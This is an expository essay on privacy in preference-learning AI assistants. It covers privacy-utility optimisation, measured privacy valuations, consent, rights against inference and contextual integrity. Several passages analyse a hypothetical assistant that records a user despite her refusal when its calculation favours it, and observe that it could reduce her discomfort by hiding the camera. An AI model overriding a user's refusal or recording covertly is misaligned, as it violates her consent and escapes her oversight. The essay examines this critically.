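Krause and Horvitz tried the method on 247,684 queries from 9,523 people who had volunteered their search data to Microsoft. They kept only queries that at least 30 people had made, and considered 31 coarse facts about the user or the query. When they ignored privacy, 14 of the facts reduced uncertainty by about 1.92 bits and the rest added almost nothing.

To set λ, the researchers surveyed people within Microsoft and received 1,451 responses. Respondents rated how sensitive each fact was and said how much search would have to improve before they would share facts that sensitive. More than half would share each fact in the survey if that doubled search performance, although only 52.6% would reveal whether they had children. Respondents were most sensitive about revealing whether they were at work while searching. They also minded a record of the general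 topics of the sites they visited more than giving their city or birth year.

The survey covered locations at several levels of detail, from region to zip code. Krause and Horvitz matched those answers to how far each level of detail identified people in the logs, which gave a λ of about 5.12. At that weight, the algorithm chose seven facts:

- whether the person searches every day
- the type of internet domain she searches from, such as .com or .edu
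- whether it is a weekday
- whether she has made the same query before
- whether she has visited the same site before
- her age group
- whether she has ever visited a sports site.

Together these gave about 1.4 bits, nearly three quarters of the maximum. The algorithm had picked occupation first but dropped it because people considered it sensitive and the other facts made it largely redundant. Collecting every topic a person was interested in scored far worse, at −1.73 against 0.83 for the chosen set, probably because a full list of interests often singles somebody out.

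This supports the earlier finding that a learner can get most of the benefit from a small amount of the right data. It is weaker evidence about how much people mind their information being used, because respondents were told that the service would use it for one query and then discard it, whereas Gumbo and Coco both keep information for a long time.

The method also needs adapting for a personal assistant. Harriet signs in to hers, so identifiability is at its maximum from the start. That removes the growing part of the privacy cost and leaves only sensitivity, which Krause and Horvitz add up fact by fact. They point out that the same formula could instead measure how easily someone could guess a sensitive attribute, such as sexual orientation. This suits an assistant better, since its user is more likely to worry about what it will infer about her than about whether it knows her name. But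 someone must then specify which attributes are sensitive for her.

### Watching people to learn whether they mind

The calculation so far assumes that the assistant knows how much Harriet minds each observation. By the third principle, the ultimate source of that information is her behavior. When she puts tape over the camera, an assistant that relies on passive observation might learn that she minds being filmed, but by then it has already filmed her. Gumbo's privacy filter had the same problem because it had to read the screen first.

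Uncertainty about how much a user minds being recorded doesn't stop the assistant from recording. Suppose it believes that five users in six lose 0.35 for each recorded booking and that the sixth loses 0.02. The average loss is 0.295, slightly less than the 0.30 that the first booking adds, so the assistant does best on average by recording one booking from everybody. Five of the six each end up 0.05 worse off than if it had guessed, but the sixth gains 0.28, which exceeds their combined loss of 0.25.

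The most direct way to avoid the circle is for the machine to ask Harriet first. Her answer is also behavior, so asking satisfies the third principle, and she decides what the answer contains. The machine can learn from one word that she objects to recording, without recording anything else.

Asking about recording can also be worthwhile. If users are evenly split between those who lose 0.35 and those who lose 0.02, an assistant that doesn't ask should record one booking, for an average of 0.615. If it asks, it can record five bookings from the people who hardly mind and none from the others, for an average of 0.671 before subtracting the 0.05 lost by asking. The answer adds 0.056, so the net gain is small. But one answer might cover many kinds of choice, which would make it much more valuable.

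However, Harriet may accept a record of her seats and refuse one of her messages. Her answer to a broad question will fit some cases badly, and narrow questions soon multiply. The legal scholar Daniel Solove (2021) argues that managing one's own privacy is a never-ending project that "does not scale". Krause and Horvitz consider a service that asks, at each request, only for the facts that would help with that request. Users would reveal less each time, but they would have more questions to answer, and somebody could combine facts from several requests.

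The assistant could instead leave recording off by default. People who wouldn't have minded being recorded would lose some benefit, but they could switch recording on later, whereas someone recorded against her will can't make other people forget what they learned. This is a strong argument for the default, but the designer chose it, and the assistant didn't learn it from anyone's behavior. The assistant's own calculation favored recording even with five objectors in six, so the designer must either give more weight to the harm of unwanted recording or follow a rule that doesn't come from adding up preferences.

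Evidence from other people can also replace evidence from Harriet. Krause and Horvitz used survey answers to set one λ for all the searchers in the logs, without studying each searcher's attitude to privacy. But people who hate giving out information are probably less likely to answer surveys or volunteer their search logs, so this evidence may understate how much people mind sharing it. The survey also let people answer that they would never share facts of a given sensitivity. Krause and Horvitz used the median response, which treats "never" as just another high answer.

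People can also send a standing signal that software checks before it records anything. *The Economics of Privacy at a Crossroads* (Acquisti, 2024) reports that after Apple began requiring apps to get permission for tracking in 2021, an overwhelming share of its mobile device users refused. A short prompt can therefore collect objections from many people with hardly any observation. It works only if the software honors the answer, and only for the kind of recording the prompt describes.

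Refusing to share data can itself reveal something about a person. Lin (2022), in *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy*, distinguishes an intrinsic preference, which is a taste for privacy itself, from an instrumental one, which is a wish to avoid economic loss when a firm uses the data. Lin explains that if drivers had only the instrumental kind, those who refused to share data about their driving would tend to be the risky ones, and an insurer could charge them more. If careful drivers also refuse because they dislike sharing their location, the refusal is much weaker evidence of risk. An assistant could avoid the problem by using an opt-out only to stop recording and inferring nothing else from it. Somebody would again have to give it this rule, since a learner that uses all its evidence would use the refusal too.

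### Putting a price on privacy

Whether the assistant asks, follows a signal or relies on other people's answers, it still needs an estimate of how much people value privacy. Economists often estimate how much people value something from what they give up to get it. By that test, people can seem to value privacy little, because many who tell researchers that they care about it hand over personal data for small rewards. This contrast is known as the privacy paradox.

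Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026; first version 2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, studied the contrast between stated privacy preferences and actual choices during the rollout of a digital wallet to thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Students also gave up data for convenience, or after reading reassuring but irrelevant information. The random order in which the wallets appeared affected which one students chose, often against their stated preferences, and telling them more about the trade-offs did not help.

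The students may have valued privacy more than their choices suggest. If the order of a list can change a student's choice, the choice is poor evidence of how much she minds losing privacy. The results also count against asking first, at least through a notice followed by a button, which Athey and colleagues think is unlikely to protect people.

A gift card experiment shows how much the measured price of privacy can change. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) recruited 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh and gave each of them one of two cards for completing a short survey. One card was worth $10 and anonymous, and the other was worth $12 but let the researchers link purchases to the shopper's name. Some shoppers received one card and could swap it for the other, while others chose between the two.

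| How the offer was made | Share who took the anonymous $10 card |
|---|---|
| Received the anonymous card, could swap | 52.1% |
| Chose, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Chose, identified card described first | 26.7% |
| Received the identified card, could swap | 9.7% |

The final options were the same in every row, but about half the shoppers in the top row treated anonymity as worth more than $2, compared with only about a tenth in the bottom row. The shoppers seem to have understood the offer, because in a separate check 95.7% preferred a $12 anonymous card to a $10 identified one. The difference between the two middle rows just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, but the difference between the top and bottom rows was far too large to be due to chance. Results from one mall can't establish a λ for everybody, but they do show that a person may not have a single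 value of λ for the assistant to discover.

Whether an assistant watches by default can affect how much its users appear to value privacy. If it records by default and measures how many people will give something up to stop it, it may find that few do, whereas if it starts with recording off and offers something in return for switching it on, it may find that many refuse. An assistant that estimates λ after recording has become normal is therefore likely to get a low figure, which then justifies more recording. Acquisti and colleagues describe a similar "vicious (or virtuous) circle", in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and give more of it away. Later evidence can't be relied on to correct the default, because the default helps to produce that evidence.

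The value of privacy also depends on what happens to the data. Lin combined an experiment with a statistical model and estimated that the intrinsic value of keeping a demographic fact private averaged between $0.14 and $2.37, depending on the fact. The instrumental value depends on what the person expects a firm to do with the information. It should be close to zero in a true assistance game, since the machine never uses what it learns against the person, but it could be large if Harriet's insurer can see her user model. A λ measured in one product may therefore be wrong for another, even for the same person and the same facts.

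Lin also found that intrinsic values varied greatly from person to person. A single λ for everyone, based on either the mean or the median, would lead to too much recording of the people who mind it most, whom the reply at the start of this discussion was meant to protect.

Some people avoid finding out what they are giving up. Svirsky (2022), in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, found that people who would pay nearly an hour's wages for privacy also gave their data away for small bonuses if they could avoid seeing the consequences. They did not behave this way when they chose between two sums of money. An assistant that learned from the choices people made without seeing the consequences would infer that they cared little about privacy. The choices they made with the consequences in view are probably closer to what they want. But the assistant can favor those choices only if it assumes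 which choices are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it can't get that assumption from the choices alone.

### Is the paradox a mistake?

According to Solove's *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, commentators usually read the paradox in one of two ways. Some take behavior to reveal that people value privacy little, and often go on to argue for less regulation. Others reply that biases and manipulation distort the behavior, so it doesn't reveal what people value. Solove thinks there is no paradox to explain. In the experiments, people decide whether to take a risk with particular data in a particular setting, but when they say in a survey that they value privacy, they express a general attitude. A shopper can let a grocery store record what milk she buys and still care a great deal about privacy, just as somebody can cross a busy road and still value her life. Solove calls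 it "a leap in logic" to infer how much people value privacy in general from what they risk in a particular case.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) supports a related view with an online field experiment, in which people's seemingly inconsistent behavior came from their uncertainty about the risk itself. Acquisti explains why that risk is hard to judge. Personal data can lead to identity theft, a lost job, a higher price, embarrassment or, rarely, physical harm. Each may be unlikely, but there are so many that neither the person nor an economist can easily work out the total expected harm.

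Acquisti adds that people protect their privacy constantly, often without noticing. They lower their voices when a stranger comes near, or step away from friends to take a call from the doctor. At Carnegie Mellon University, the share of Facebook users who made their date of birth public fell from 86% in 2005 to 22% in 2009. Following the psychologist Irwin Altman, he treats privacy as control over a boundary that people open to some and close to others. Someone who tells a friend a secret is therefore exercising privacy, and their privacy is violated only if the friend repeats it.

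If that is right, C(A) is incomplete. It depends only on which facts the service learns, but the cost to Harriet also depends on who receives them and what for. Krause and Horvitz acknowledge that people's willingness to share varies with both, so their survey described a single low-risk use. Acquisti's example is a study in which patients with HIV refused to let clinics use electronic records to trace them. Acquisti suspects that the patients didn't trust the clinics to keep the records confidential, and that more would agree if they did, though an economist might count their refusal as a strong taste for concealment.

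Solove's argument shows that we can't infer that people place little value on privacy in general from their willingness to disclose something for a small reward. The argument doesn't provide an estimate of how much a person values privacy, but it does help identify which estimates the assistant could use. If Harriet understands what a record of her flight bookings would contain and agrees to it in return for better seats, her agreement is fair evidence of how much she minds that record, but very poor evidence of how much she would mind a camera in the kitchen.

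### When higher stakes outweigh a refusal

Suppose the assistant has solved the measurement problem and knows that each recorded booking reduces Harriet's payoff by exactly 0.35. For an ordinary flight, it records nothing. Now suppose an injury would make the wrong seat agony for her for eleven hours, so that the booking matters a hundred times as much. The best number of bookings to record rises from zero to eleven, although she dislikes being recorded exactly as much as before. Going from nine to eleven adds about 0.79 to her payoff through a better choice of seat and subtracts 0.70 for the lost privacy, while going from eleven to thirteen would add only 0.47 for the same loss.

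| How much the booking matters | Best number to record | Privacy cost to Harriet | Net payoff from recording | Net payoff from one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.05 | 7.91 | 9.75 |
| 100 | 11 | 3.85 | 94.98 | 97.95 |
| 1,000 | 19 | 6.65 | 991.77 | 979.95 |

A smaller change than an injury can also reverse the original result. If the loss of privacy counts as 0.35 per booking, the assistant should start recording once the right seat matters about 17% more to Harriet than it did. Recording also becomes easier to justify as a general assistant does more for its user, because the same recording can improve several choices. Suppose an hour of recording improves two equally important choices, each by as much as recording one booking improves the choice of seat. That hour is worth 0.60 to Harriet, while the loss of privacy still counts as 0.35. An assistant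 that would not record her just to book flights would therefore do so if it also planned her meals.

A serious defense of the calculation starts from Russell's test, in which Harriet compares two possible lives in full detail. In one, the assistant records eleven bookings and she almost certainly gets the seat she needs; in the other, it records nothing and she has an even chance of eleven hours in pain. If the figures are right, she prefers the first life, 94.98 to 50. An assistant that declined to record would spare her a loss of 3.85 but take away far more in expected benefit. People accept similar trade-offs when they undress for a doctor. If Harriet minds being recorded more than 0.35 suggests, the right response is to raise the figure. But a figure so high that nothing could outweigh it would rule out a single recording even to save her life, and few people seem to feel that way about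 a flight booking.

But Harriet may have refused. A patient can be entitled to refuse an examination that would benefit her, and a doctor who went ahead anyway would have done something wrong even if her health improved. The calculation leaves out this entitlement. It counts Harriet's refusal only as evidence of how much she would mind losing privacy, and once the assistant knows that, the refusal has no further effect.

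The figures are also the assistant's own estimates. If it overrates the importance of the booking, or underrates how much Harriet minds being recorded, it will record her when it shouldn't, and she can't undo that. The gift-card experiment suggests that an assistant that already records people will tend to underrate how much they mind. An assistant that counts only the discomfort she feels has an even worse incentive, because it can remove almost all of that discomfort by hiding the camera. Russell's definition of preference avoids this in principle, since Harriet would see the hidden camera in the film of her life and could object to it. In practice, she can't react to a camera she doesn't know about, so her behavior will never show the assistant that she objects.

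Asking is better for Harriet than recording at most of the stakes in the table. When the booking matters a hundred times as much, one question nets 97.95 and eleven recordings net 94.98. Much of the apparent conflict between her comfort and her privacy therefore comes from assuming that the assistant can only watch. But asking doesn't remove the conflict entirely. At a thousand times the original stakes, nineteen recordings beat a single question. Even if the assistant asks first, recording five bookings to check her answer would gain her about 8.2 and lose her 1.75. A longer conversation might do better still, but as long as her answers leave some doubt, high enough stakes would justify watching her as well.

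Krause and Horvitz also describe a version of their method that doesn't give way like this. It maximizes usefulness subject to a hard limit on the privacy cost:

maximize U(A) subject to C(A) ≤ B

For a single decision, the two versions can be hard to tell apart, because the designer can search for a λ that keeps the assistant within the limit. They behave differently when the stakes change. With a fixed λ, the assistant records more as the booking becomes more important. With a limit B of 0.35, it records one booking whether the seat matters ten times as much or a thousand, and with a limit of zero it records none.

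The limit can leave Harriet worse off. With the injury, recording one booking nets 79.65, about 15 less than recording eleven. If the limit rules out all recording and the assistant can't ask, she is left with a guess worth 50. If the assistant can ask, she loses nothing, because asking nets more than recording.

Someone still has to choose the limit B. If the assistant infers it from Harriet's behavior, the limit is one more estimated preference, with all the difficulties of estimating λ. If she sets it herself, the assistant has to respect the limit even when it calculates that she would be better off if it didn't. That is closer to how people treat a right, but Russell's first principle doesn't explain why the assistant should treat the limit that way.

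## Whether consent and privacy rights should limit inference

Suppose Harriet tells her assistant not to record her flight bookings. If her refusal is a limit, the assistant must stop recording them, even when doing so would leave her better off. Philosophers call such a limit a side constraint, a term from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A side constraint is not itself a goal but rules out some ways of pursuing one.

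The case for a constraint is clearest when other people would benefit. Munch (2021), in *Don't Look*, imagines a fashion model called David whose looks give enormous pleasure to everyone who sees him. A head of government, persuaded by a book on utilitarianism, has civil servants film David all day against his will and broadcast the result. Suppose David loses 1,000 units of well-being from the loss of privacy and each viewer gains a hundredth of a unit. The broadcast does more good than harm once more than 100,000 people watch. A higher estimate of David's loss only raises the number of viewers required. Munch leaves open whether the broadcast could be permissible, but he expects many people to feel that it wrongs David.

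When a company pools data from its users, recording a few people who refused could slightly improve the service for a hundred million others. Adding up everyone's preferences may then favor recording those few people.

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, can reply that these calculations omit some harms. If the government can film David, it can film anyone, so everyone has something to fear. A machine may also underestimate how much people mind being recorded. A firm rule against recording anyone who refuses may give better results over time than judging each case separately. On this view, designers should build in the rule solely for its results.

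That covers most real cases, but not a watcher whom nobody ever detects. Elliott and Soifer (2022), in *AI Technologies, Privacy, and Security*, discuss Tony Doyle's "perfect voyeur", who observes a woman and never uses what he learns to harm her. He causes no fear and sets no precedent. A consequentialist who counts only experiences must conclude that he did nothing bad. One who counts preferences can say that the woman lost something she wanted, but the satisfaction of enough voyeurs would still outweigh her loss. Anyone who finds both answers unacceptable has a reason to treat privacy as a constraint.

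Absolute constraints would also stop the assistant from switching on a camera Harriet has forbidden, even if she had collapsed at home and it could find her no other way. Few people would want it to leave the camera off. Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, defend a right that gives way in some such cases. They distinguish infringing a right, which is acting against it, from violating it, which is doing so when it is wrong all things considered. A detective may justifiably uncover parts of a suspect's private life, but that doesn't entitle him to learn everything about her or to tell whomever he likes.

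This kind of right can forbid recording that a simple weighing of gains and losses would allow. When the right seat mattered a thousand times as much as usual, recording nineteen of Harriet's bookings came out ahead of asking her one question by about 12 units, or roughly 1% of what was at stake. An assistant that only weighs gains and losses would record her for that gain, while one that respects a right could refuse to override her for so little and still switch on the camera when she collapses. Rumbold and Wilson don't say how large the benefit must be to justify overriding the right, so a designer would have to decide.

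### Recordings that no human reads

Harriet's recordings may be stored without anyone ever opening them. Richard Posner, then a US federal judge, argued in the *Washington Post* in 2005 that automated collection and sorting of data can't by themselves invade privacy, because a computer isn't sentient. He thought automated sorting even protected people, since it kept most of the data away from intelligence officers.

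Whether collecting information about a person invades her privacy depends on what privacy is. According to access accounts, she loses privacy only when someone actually accesses the information. According to control accounts, she loses it as soon as she no longer controls who can. In *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, Macnish (2018) applies both accounts to the bulk collection that Snowden revealed. The collection invaded privacy on an enormous scale if the control account is correct, but on a much smaller scale if the access account is correct.

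The best-known objection to control accounts comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Suppose a neighbor acquires an X-ray device that lets him see into your safe, but he hasn't used it. You no longer control whether he looks. Munch explains that Thomson and many others think the neighbor violates your privacy only when he uses the device. Macnish also rejects the control account, but he doesn't conclude that seizing people's data is harmless, since whoever holds the data can look at it later.

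Access accounts of privacy face a problem if they require a human reader. Suppose an insurer's software scans Harriet's messages, finds a mention of chest pains, raises her premium and deletes the messages, and no employee ever learns about the chest pains. It seems more natural to say that the insurer gained access through its software, as it might have through a clerk, than to say that Harriet kept her privacy because no human read her messages.

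Another response is to distinguish having privacy from having a right to it. Munch, in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy*, discusses the view that a person has privacy with respect to a fact when others don't know it. He argues that the NSA's data collection didn't reduce privacy in this sense but might still have violated people's right to it. Similarly, if an assistant records Harriet after she refuses, she may have a complaint even if nobody has learned anything from the recording.

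Elliott and Soifer think most worries about AI and privacy are really about security, or protection from people who would use the information to do harm. They identify a separate interest in privacy itself, which comes from caring how other people see us. Someone who wants to seem witty chooses which remarks to make, watches whether anyone laughs, and learns something about herself from the result. She can do this only because she knows more about herself than her audience does.

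Their account partly supports Posner, because a program without understanding doesn't think less of anyone. But a program that silently builds a profile gives Harriet no reaction to learn from and no chance to notice she has made the wrong impression.

Posner's argument does little to defend a preference learner, because a preference learner is useful only if it acts on what it has learned. Suppose the assistant infers from Harriet's searches that she is pregnant, and suggests a larger car while she is sharing her screen at work. Her colleagues would then know about the pregnancy, even though no human read the recordings.

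### Can an inference violate a right?

Suppose Harriet willingly lets the assistant see her bookings. It works out from these and her complaints about sleeping badly that she is afraid of flying, which she has never told anyone. She agreed to reveal everything the assistant saw. Has it wronged her by drawing the conclusion?

Thomson's view in *The Right to Privacy* (1975) suggests that a system doesn't violate people's privacy rights by inferring facts about them from behavior they let it observe. She held that people have no right to have a fact about them stay unknown, only rights against certain ways of finding it out, such as breaking into a safe. They can waive those rights by accident. If a couple shout at each other with the windows open, a passer-by who stops to listen is rude but violates no right of theirs. Rumbold and Wilson point out that the same logic seems to cover whatever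 an observer can infer, so someone who lets you look at her school photograph can't complain if you work out from it that she was unhappy.

In 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans launched Radar, an app that monitored the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed and alerted the subscriber when someone seemed distressed. The people it monitored weren't told and hadn't agreed. Samaritans said privacy wasn't an issue because the tweets were public. Many Twitter users disagreed, and the charity withdrew the app nine days after its launch.

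Rumbold and Wilson argue that such a use of public information can violate a right. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To waive a right is to do something intentionally. A driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in her car hasn't given the car away.
2. So a person who reveals something by accident hasn't waived her right to privacy over it.
3. A person can intentionally reveal one fact without realizing that others can infer a second fact from it.
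4. If she would have wanted to keep the second fact private, she has revealed it only by accident, and her right still covers it.

Rumbold and Wilson illustrate this with Annabel, a famous actress who publishes her DNA under her own name to encourage people to donate theirs for research. She doesn't realize that a specialist could detect her rare genetic disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, detects the disorder and tells the newspapers. Annabel intended to publish her DNA but not her diagnosis, so they conclude that Brian violates her right to privacy.

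Rumbold and Wilson also supply the best counterexample to their own view. Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces her disorder from the stories she tells. If her right covers inferred facts, Holmes infringes it just by making the deduction, even if he never tells anyone. They accept this, but they limit the duty in three ways. People are not at fault for conclusions they can't help drawing, such as that a friend who serves a bad coq au vin did not spend the summer at cookery school. The right doesn't cover judgments of character. And it binds only people who have reason to think that the fact is private and that the person it concerns wants to keep it so.

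The last limit lets them accept some inferences from the same tweets and reject others. Detecting flu is probably acceptable, because few people hide it and the users are already tweeting about their symptoms. Detecting suicidal thoughts isn't, because most people would consider them private.

But people differ in what they consider private, which is a problem for a machine that learns from averages. In another of Rumbold and Wilson's examples, an English villager circulates a photograph of a neighbor in her garden with her hair down. The neighbor is an Orthodox Jew and considers the photograph highly personal. They reply that a reasonable observer should allow for the chance that someone belongs to a minority with different norms. An assistant that applied the typical user's attitudes to everybody would make the villager's mistake with every user whose norms differ in this way.

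### Legitimate steps to an unwelcome conclusion

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the opposite view. Under his Inference Principle, someone who obtains information legitimately can infer anything he likes from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In one of his cases, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom knows from a textbook that people on dialysis have kidneys that don't work, so he infers that Smith's kidneys don't work. Smith didn't know that Tom could infer this from the dialysis and would rather he hadn't found out.

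Mainz asks which step could have violated Smith's right to privacy. Smith chose to tell Tom about the dialysis, anyone may read a textbook, and combining the two takes only ordinary logic. Thomson held that merely knowing a fact about someone can't violate their right to privacy. If she is correct, and every step toward knowing the fact was legitimate, then Tom didn't violate Smith's right. Mainz compares this with Nozick's theory of property, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just starting point through just steps.

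Mainz makes the same argument about inferences drawn with machine learning. In his example, Jones likes to talk to his neighbor Tim, a data scientist, about his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that owners of that truck very probably vote Republican. Jones would prefer to keep his own politics private. Mainz argues that if Tim knew beforehand that he couldn't resist the inference, Rumbold and Wilson's view would require him to put his fingers in his ears when Jones started talking about the truck. If Tim lacked the logic to draw the conclusion, their view might even give him a duty not to take a logic course.

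Mainz also disputes that people can waive rights only on purpose. On some accounts, consent depends on what a person communicates, and people sometimes communicate more than they intend. Someone who nods at an auction, for example, may have made a bid without meaning to. But even if people can consent by accident, whether publishing DNA communicates consent to a diagnosis depends on what people generally understand by publishing it.

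A concession in one of Mainz's footnotes matters more for preference learners than his main argument. Suppose Tom had asked about the dialysis because he knew what he could infer from it, and knew that Smith didn't realize this and would object. Mainz says Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, in which case the Inference Principle wouldn't protect him. A company that collects bookings to infer things its users don't expect is in much the same position. It can't rely on the principle unless its users understand what it is trying to learn.

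Munch argues on Rumbold and Wilson's side, but without relying on intentions. He considers statistical inferences, which have the form:

Most Fs are Gs.
*a* is an F.
So *a* is probably a G.

Such an inference supports only a degree of confidence, whereas someone who looks into a safe can know what is inside. Munch asks why ordinary privacy violations are wrong and whether the same reasons apply to a confident guess. One common reason is that others may use the information to harm the person. An employer who would pass over someone known to have cancer might also pass her over if he thought there was a 90% chance she had it. If fear of such treatment explains why he shouldn't read her medical file, it also counts against predicting what the file contains.

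The difficulty is that people guess things about each other all the time. Someone who notices a colleague's new haircut and suspects a new relationship has hardly done the same thing as someone who reads about it in the colleague's diary, even if both end up equally confident. Mainz can easily explain the difference, because the diary reader obtained the information illegitimately. Munch can reply that his argument concerns only guesses that threaten the interests privacy protects, which guesses based on a haircut seldom do. Elsewhere in the dissertation, he goes further and argues that people may sometimes have a duty to suspend judgment about others' private affairs. He admits that this relies on controversial claims about how far we control our beliefs.

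Much of the appeal of the Inference Principle comes from the worry about policing thought, and that worry is weaker for a machine. Tim can't easily stop himself from drawing a conclusion, and a duty to avoid his neighbor's conversation would be a burden. But a designer can keep an assistant from estimating its user's sexual orientation without limiting anyone's freedom of thought. Mainz would answer that Tim's computer wrongs nobody by running the calculation. Even if he is right, restricting the calculation would be reasonable, because the restriction burdens people very little and the result can do a lot of damage.

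A ban on inference can also be hard to apply. A system like Gumbo writes its conclusions as sentences, which a designer can search and delete. But if a system stores what it has learned as numerical weights, those weights may lead it to recommend trains to Harriet even though nobody has ever asked whether she is afraid of flying. It is easier for the designer to control which questions the system tries to answer, what it stores in a readable form, and what it reveals or acts on. Rumbold and Wilson's rule fits these decisions well. With a list of subjects that most people want to keep private, such as health, religion and sexuality, an assistant can avoid those subjects without first working out how a particular user feels about them.

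### Judging the flow of information

Gumbo's privacy filter is based on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, under which the appropriateness of a flow of information depends on the norms of its setting, even when the information is public. Rumbold and Wilson summarize those norms as depending on the type of information, who the subject, sender and recipient are, and the terms on which the sender passes it on, such as confidentiality or sale.

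Changing any of these can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Suppose Harriet tells her doctor in confidence that she is afraid of flying. The doctor follows the norms of medicine if he tells a colleague who is treating her, but breaks them if he tells the airline, even though the fact is the same and Harriet shared it freely. The theory also explains what went wrong with Radar. People who tweet expect others to read their posts, but they don't expect a program to collect the posts, assess their mental health and send the result to an acquaintance.

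An inference creates a new type of information, so this theory can judge it separately from the data behind it. Harriet's assistant may properly receive her bookings and keep a conclusion about her seat preference. A conclusion about her mental health needs its own justification, because people usually share such facts under stricter terms. On this theory, Tom's deduction about Smith's kidneys seems innocent because Tom is a friend and a doctor whom Smith chose to tell about his treatment. The same deduction by an advertising company wouldn't seem innocent.

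Rumbold and Wilson think the theory needs an account of when people waive their rights, and they try to provide one. In their view, Samaritans' mistake was more to assume that users had given up their protection by posting publicly than to overlook the norms of Twitter, and correcting that mistake requires such an account.

Another difficulty is that people have no settled norms for a machine that reads all their mail. In *Privacy in Context* (2009), Nissenbaum starts from the established norms of the nearest familiar setting and then asks whether a new practice serves that setting's purposes better. But the nearest setting isn't obvious for an AI personal assistant, which resembles a secretary when it books flights, a friend when it hears about a quarrel, and a nurse when it notices that its user isn't sleeping.

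A general assistant also combines material from all these settings. If it followed contextual integrity strictly, it would not combine what it learned from Harriet's medical messages with her work calendar unless she had reason to want that. It would then be less likely to suggest that she ask for help with her fear of flying. Some of the most useful guesses about unvoiced needs depend on combining information from different settings.

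### Consent to what nobody can foresee

Consent seems to avoid these disputes. If Harriet agrees to the recording and to whatever the assistant infers from it, Thomson, Mainz, and Rumbold and Wilson can all accept that she has waived her right. But she must have some idea of what she is agreeing to.

Most privacy law relies on companies telling people what they will do with personal data, and on people deciding whether to accept. *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, a chapter of *The Privacy Fallacy*, traces this practice to the Fair Information Principles, a set of American guidelines from 1973. When a shop asked for a telephone number so that it could call about an order, a customer could understand the exchange. Today the shop may sell her details to a data broker, which combines them with other records and sells the conclusions it draws.

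Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that the average person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site and app they used. According to the chapter, another study found that less than 5% of people read these policies, and simpler wording doesn't make people understand them better or choose differently.

Even someone who reads a privacy notice carefully would have trouble knowing what a preference learner might infer from their behavior. The notice "We use your bookings to learn what you like" is short, clear and true, but customers can't learn from it that their bookings may reveal a fear of flying. The company may not know that either until it has trained the system.

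In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013), Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict facts that those users had disclosed elsewhere. Their model correctly identified which was which 88% of the time when given one gay man and one straight man, and 85% of the time when given a Democrat and a Republican. Few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly connected with being gay, so they couldn't have protected themselves by avoiding a few obvious pages. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence, though the two have no obvious connection.

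A model that scores 88% on pairs can still be wrong about most of the men it flags as gay. Such a model might flag 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men. If 5% of men are gay, it would flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men in a group of 1,000, so about 17% of the men it flagged would be gay. It would threaten the privacy of the gay men it identified and mislabel many more straight men, without the consent of either group.

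Language models have made this kind of inference much easier because they don't need a separate training set for each trait. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85% of the time. In one example, a writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic maneuver associated with Melbourne. People had supplied the correct answers by studying the same users, so the test included only facts that a careful human could work out and didn't measure how well models find things that people would miss. The models were about a hundred times cheaper than human investigators, and later models are more capable.

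Old consent is unreliable because people gave it based on what their data could reveal at the time. Someone who agreed in 2013 to let a company keep her comments couldn't have known what a language model would extract from them ten years later.

Instead of asking for consent to each recording, an assistant could ask for consent to inferences, and it is better to ask in advance about whole subjects than about each inference. By the time an assistant asks "May I work out whether you're depressed?", it has probably begun to suspect so, and Harriet can tell from the question. If asked about subjects, she could allow inferences about travel and food, forbid any about her health, and later change her mind. She would lose some help she might have valued, but she could understand the choice without predicting what each piece of data might reveal.

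Mainz says that when people withdraw consent from a company like Google, we normally take this to mean that the company should stop making inferences, not that its earlier inferences were violations. But an assistant's earlier inferences remain in its user model and continue to affect what it does. For withdrawal to protect Harriet from then on, the company has to delete those inferences as well as the recordings.

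### What other people reveal

Harriet's consent also can't cover everyone her data describes. Her husband appears in her calendar, her messages and the background of her calls, and wearable recorders capture him directly. Even if nothing records him, the assistant may learn about him from her choices, such as when she always books the aisle seat because he likes the window seat.

Mainz discusses a woman who has never joined Facebook. Her friends have said publicly how they vote, and Facebook infers how she votes because friends often agree. Critics object that she supplied none of the information. Mainz replies that if the inference violated her right to privacy, people would violate each other's rights constantly, because almost anything one person reveals says something about someone else. He suggests that Facebook may still be at fault for how it uses the inference, or for how it learned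 who her friends were. Facebook invited users to upload their contacts without asking the people listed.

Her silence may do little to protect her. Suppose two parties are equally popular, each friend votes as she does with probability 0.7, and the friends' votes are otherwise independent. A company that knows nothing about her or her friends will guess her vote correctly half the time. If it knows how five friends vote and goes with the majority, it will be right about 84% of the time, and with nine friends, about 90%. Real friends influence one another, so each additional friend reveals less than this, but she can't stop any of them from disclosing their votes.

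Official statistics can have a similar effect. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* describes guessing a person's race or ethnicity from her address alone, by assuming she belongs to the largest group in her census block. These guesses have an average precision of 75% for 98% of respondents, even though the Census Bureau alters its figures to protect individuals. The note doesn't treat this as a failure of protection, because the Bureau publishes the figures partly to allow this kind of conclusion. A right that forbade every inference from other people's data would rule out much of statistics.

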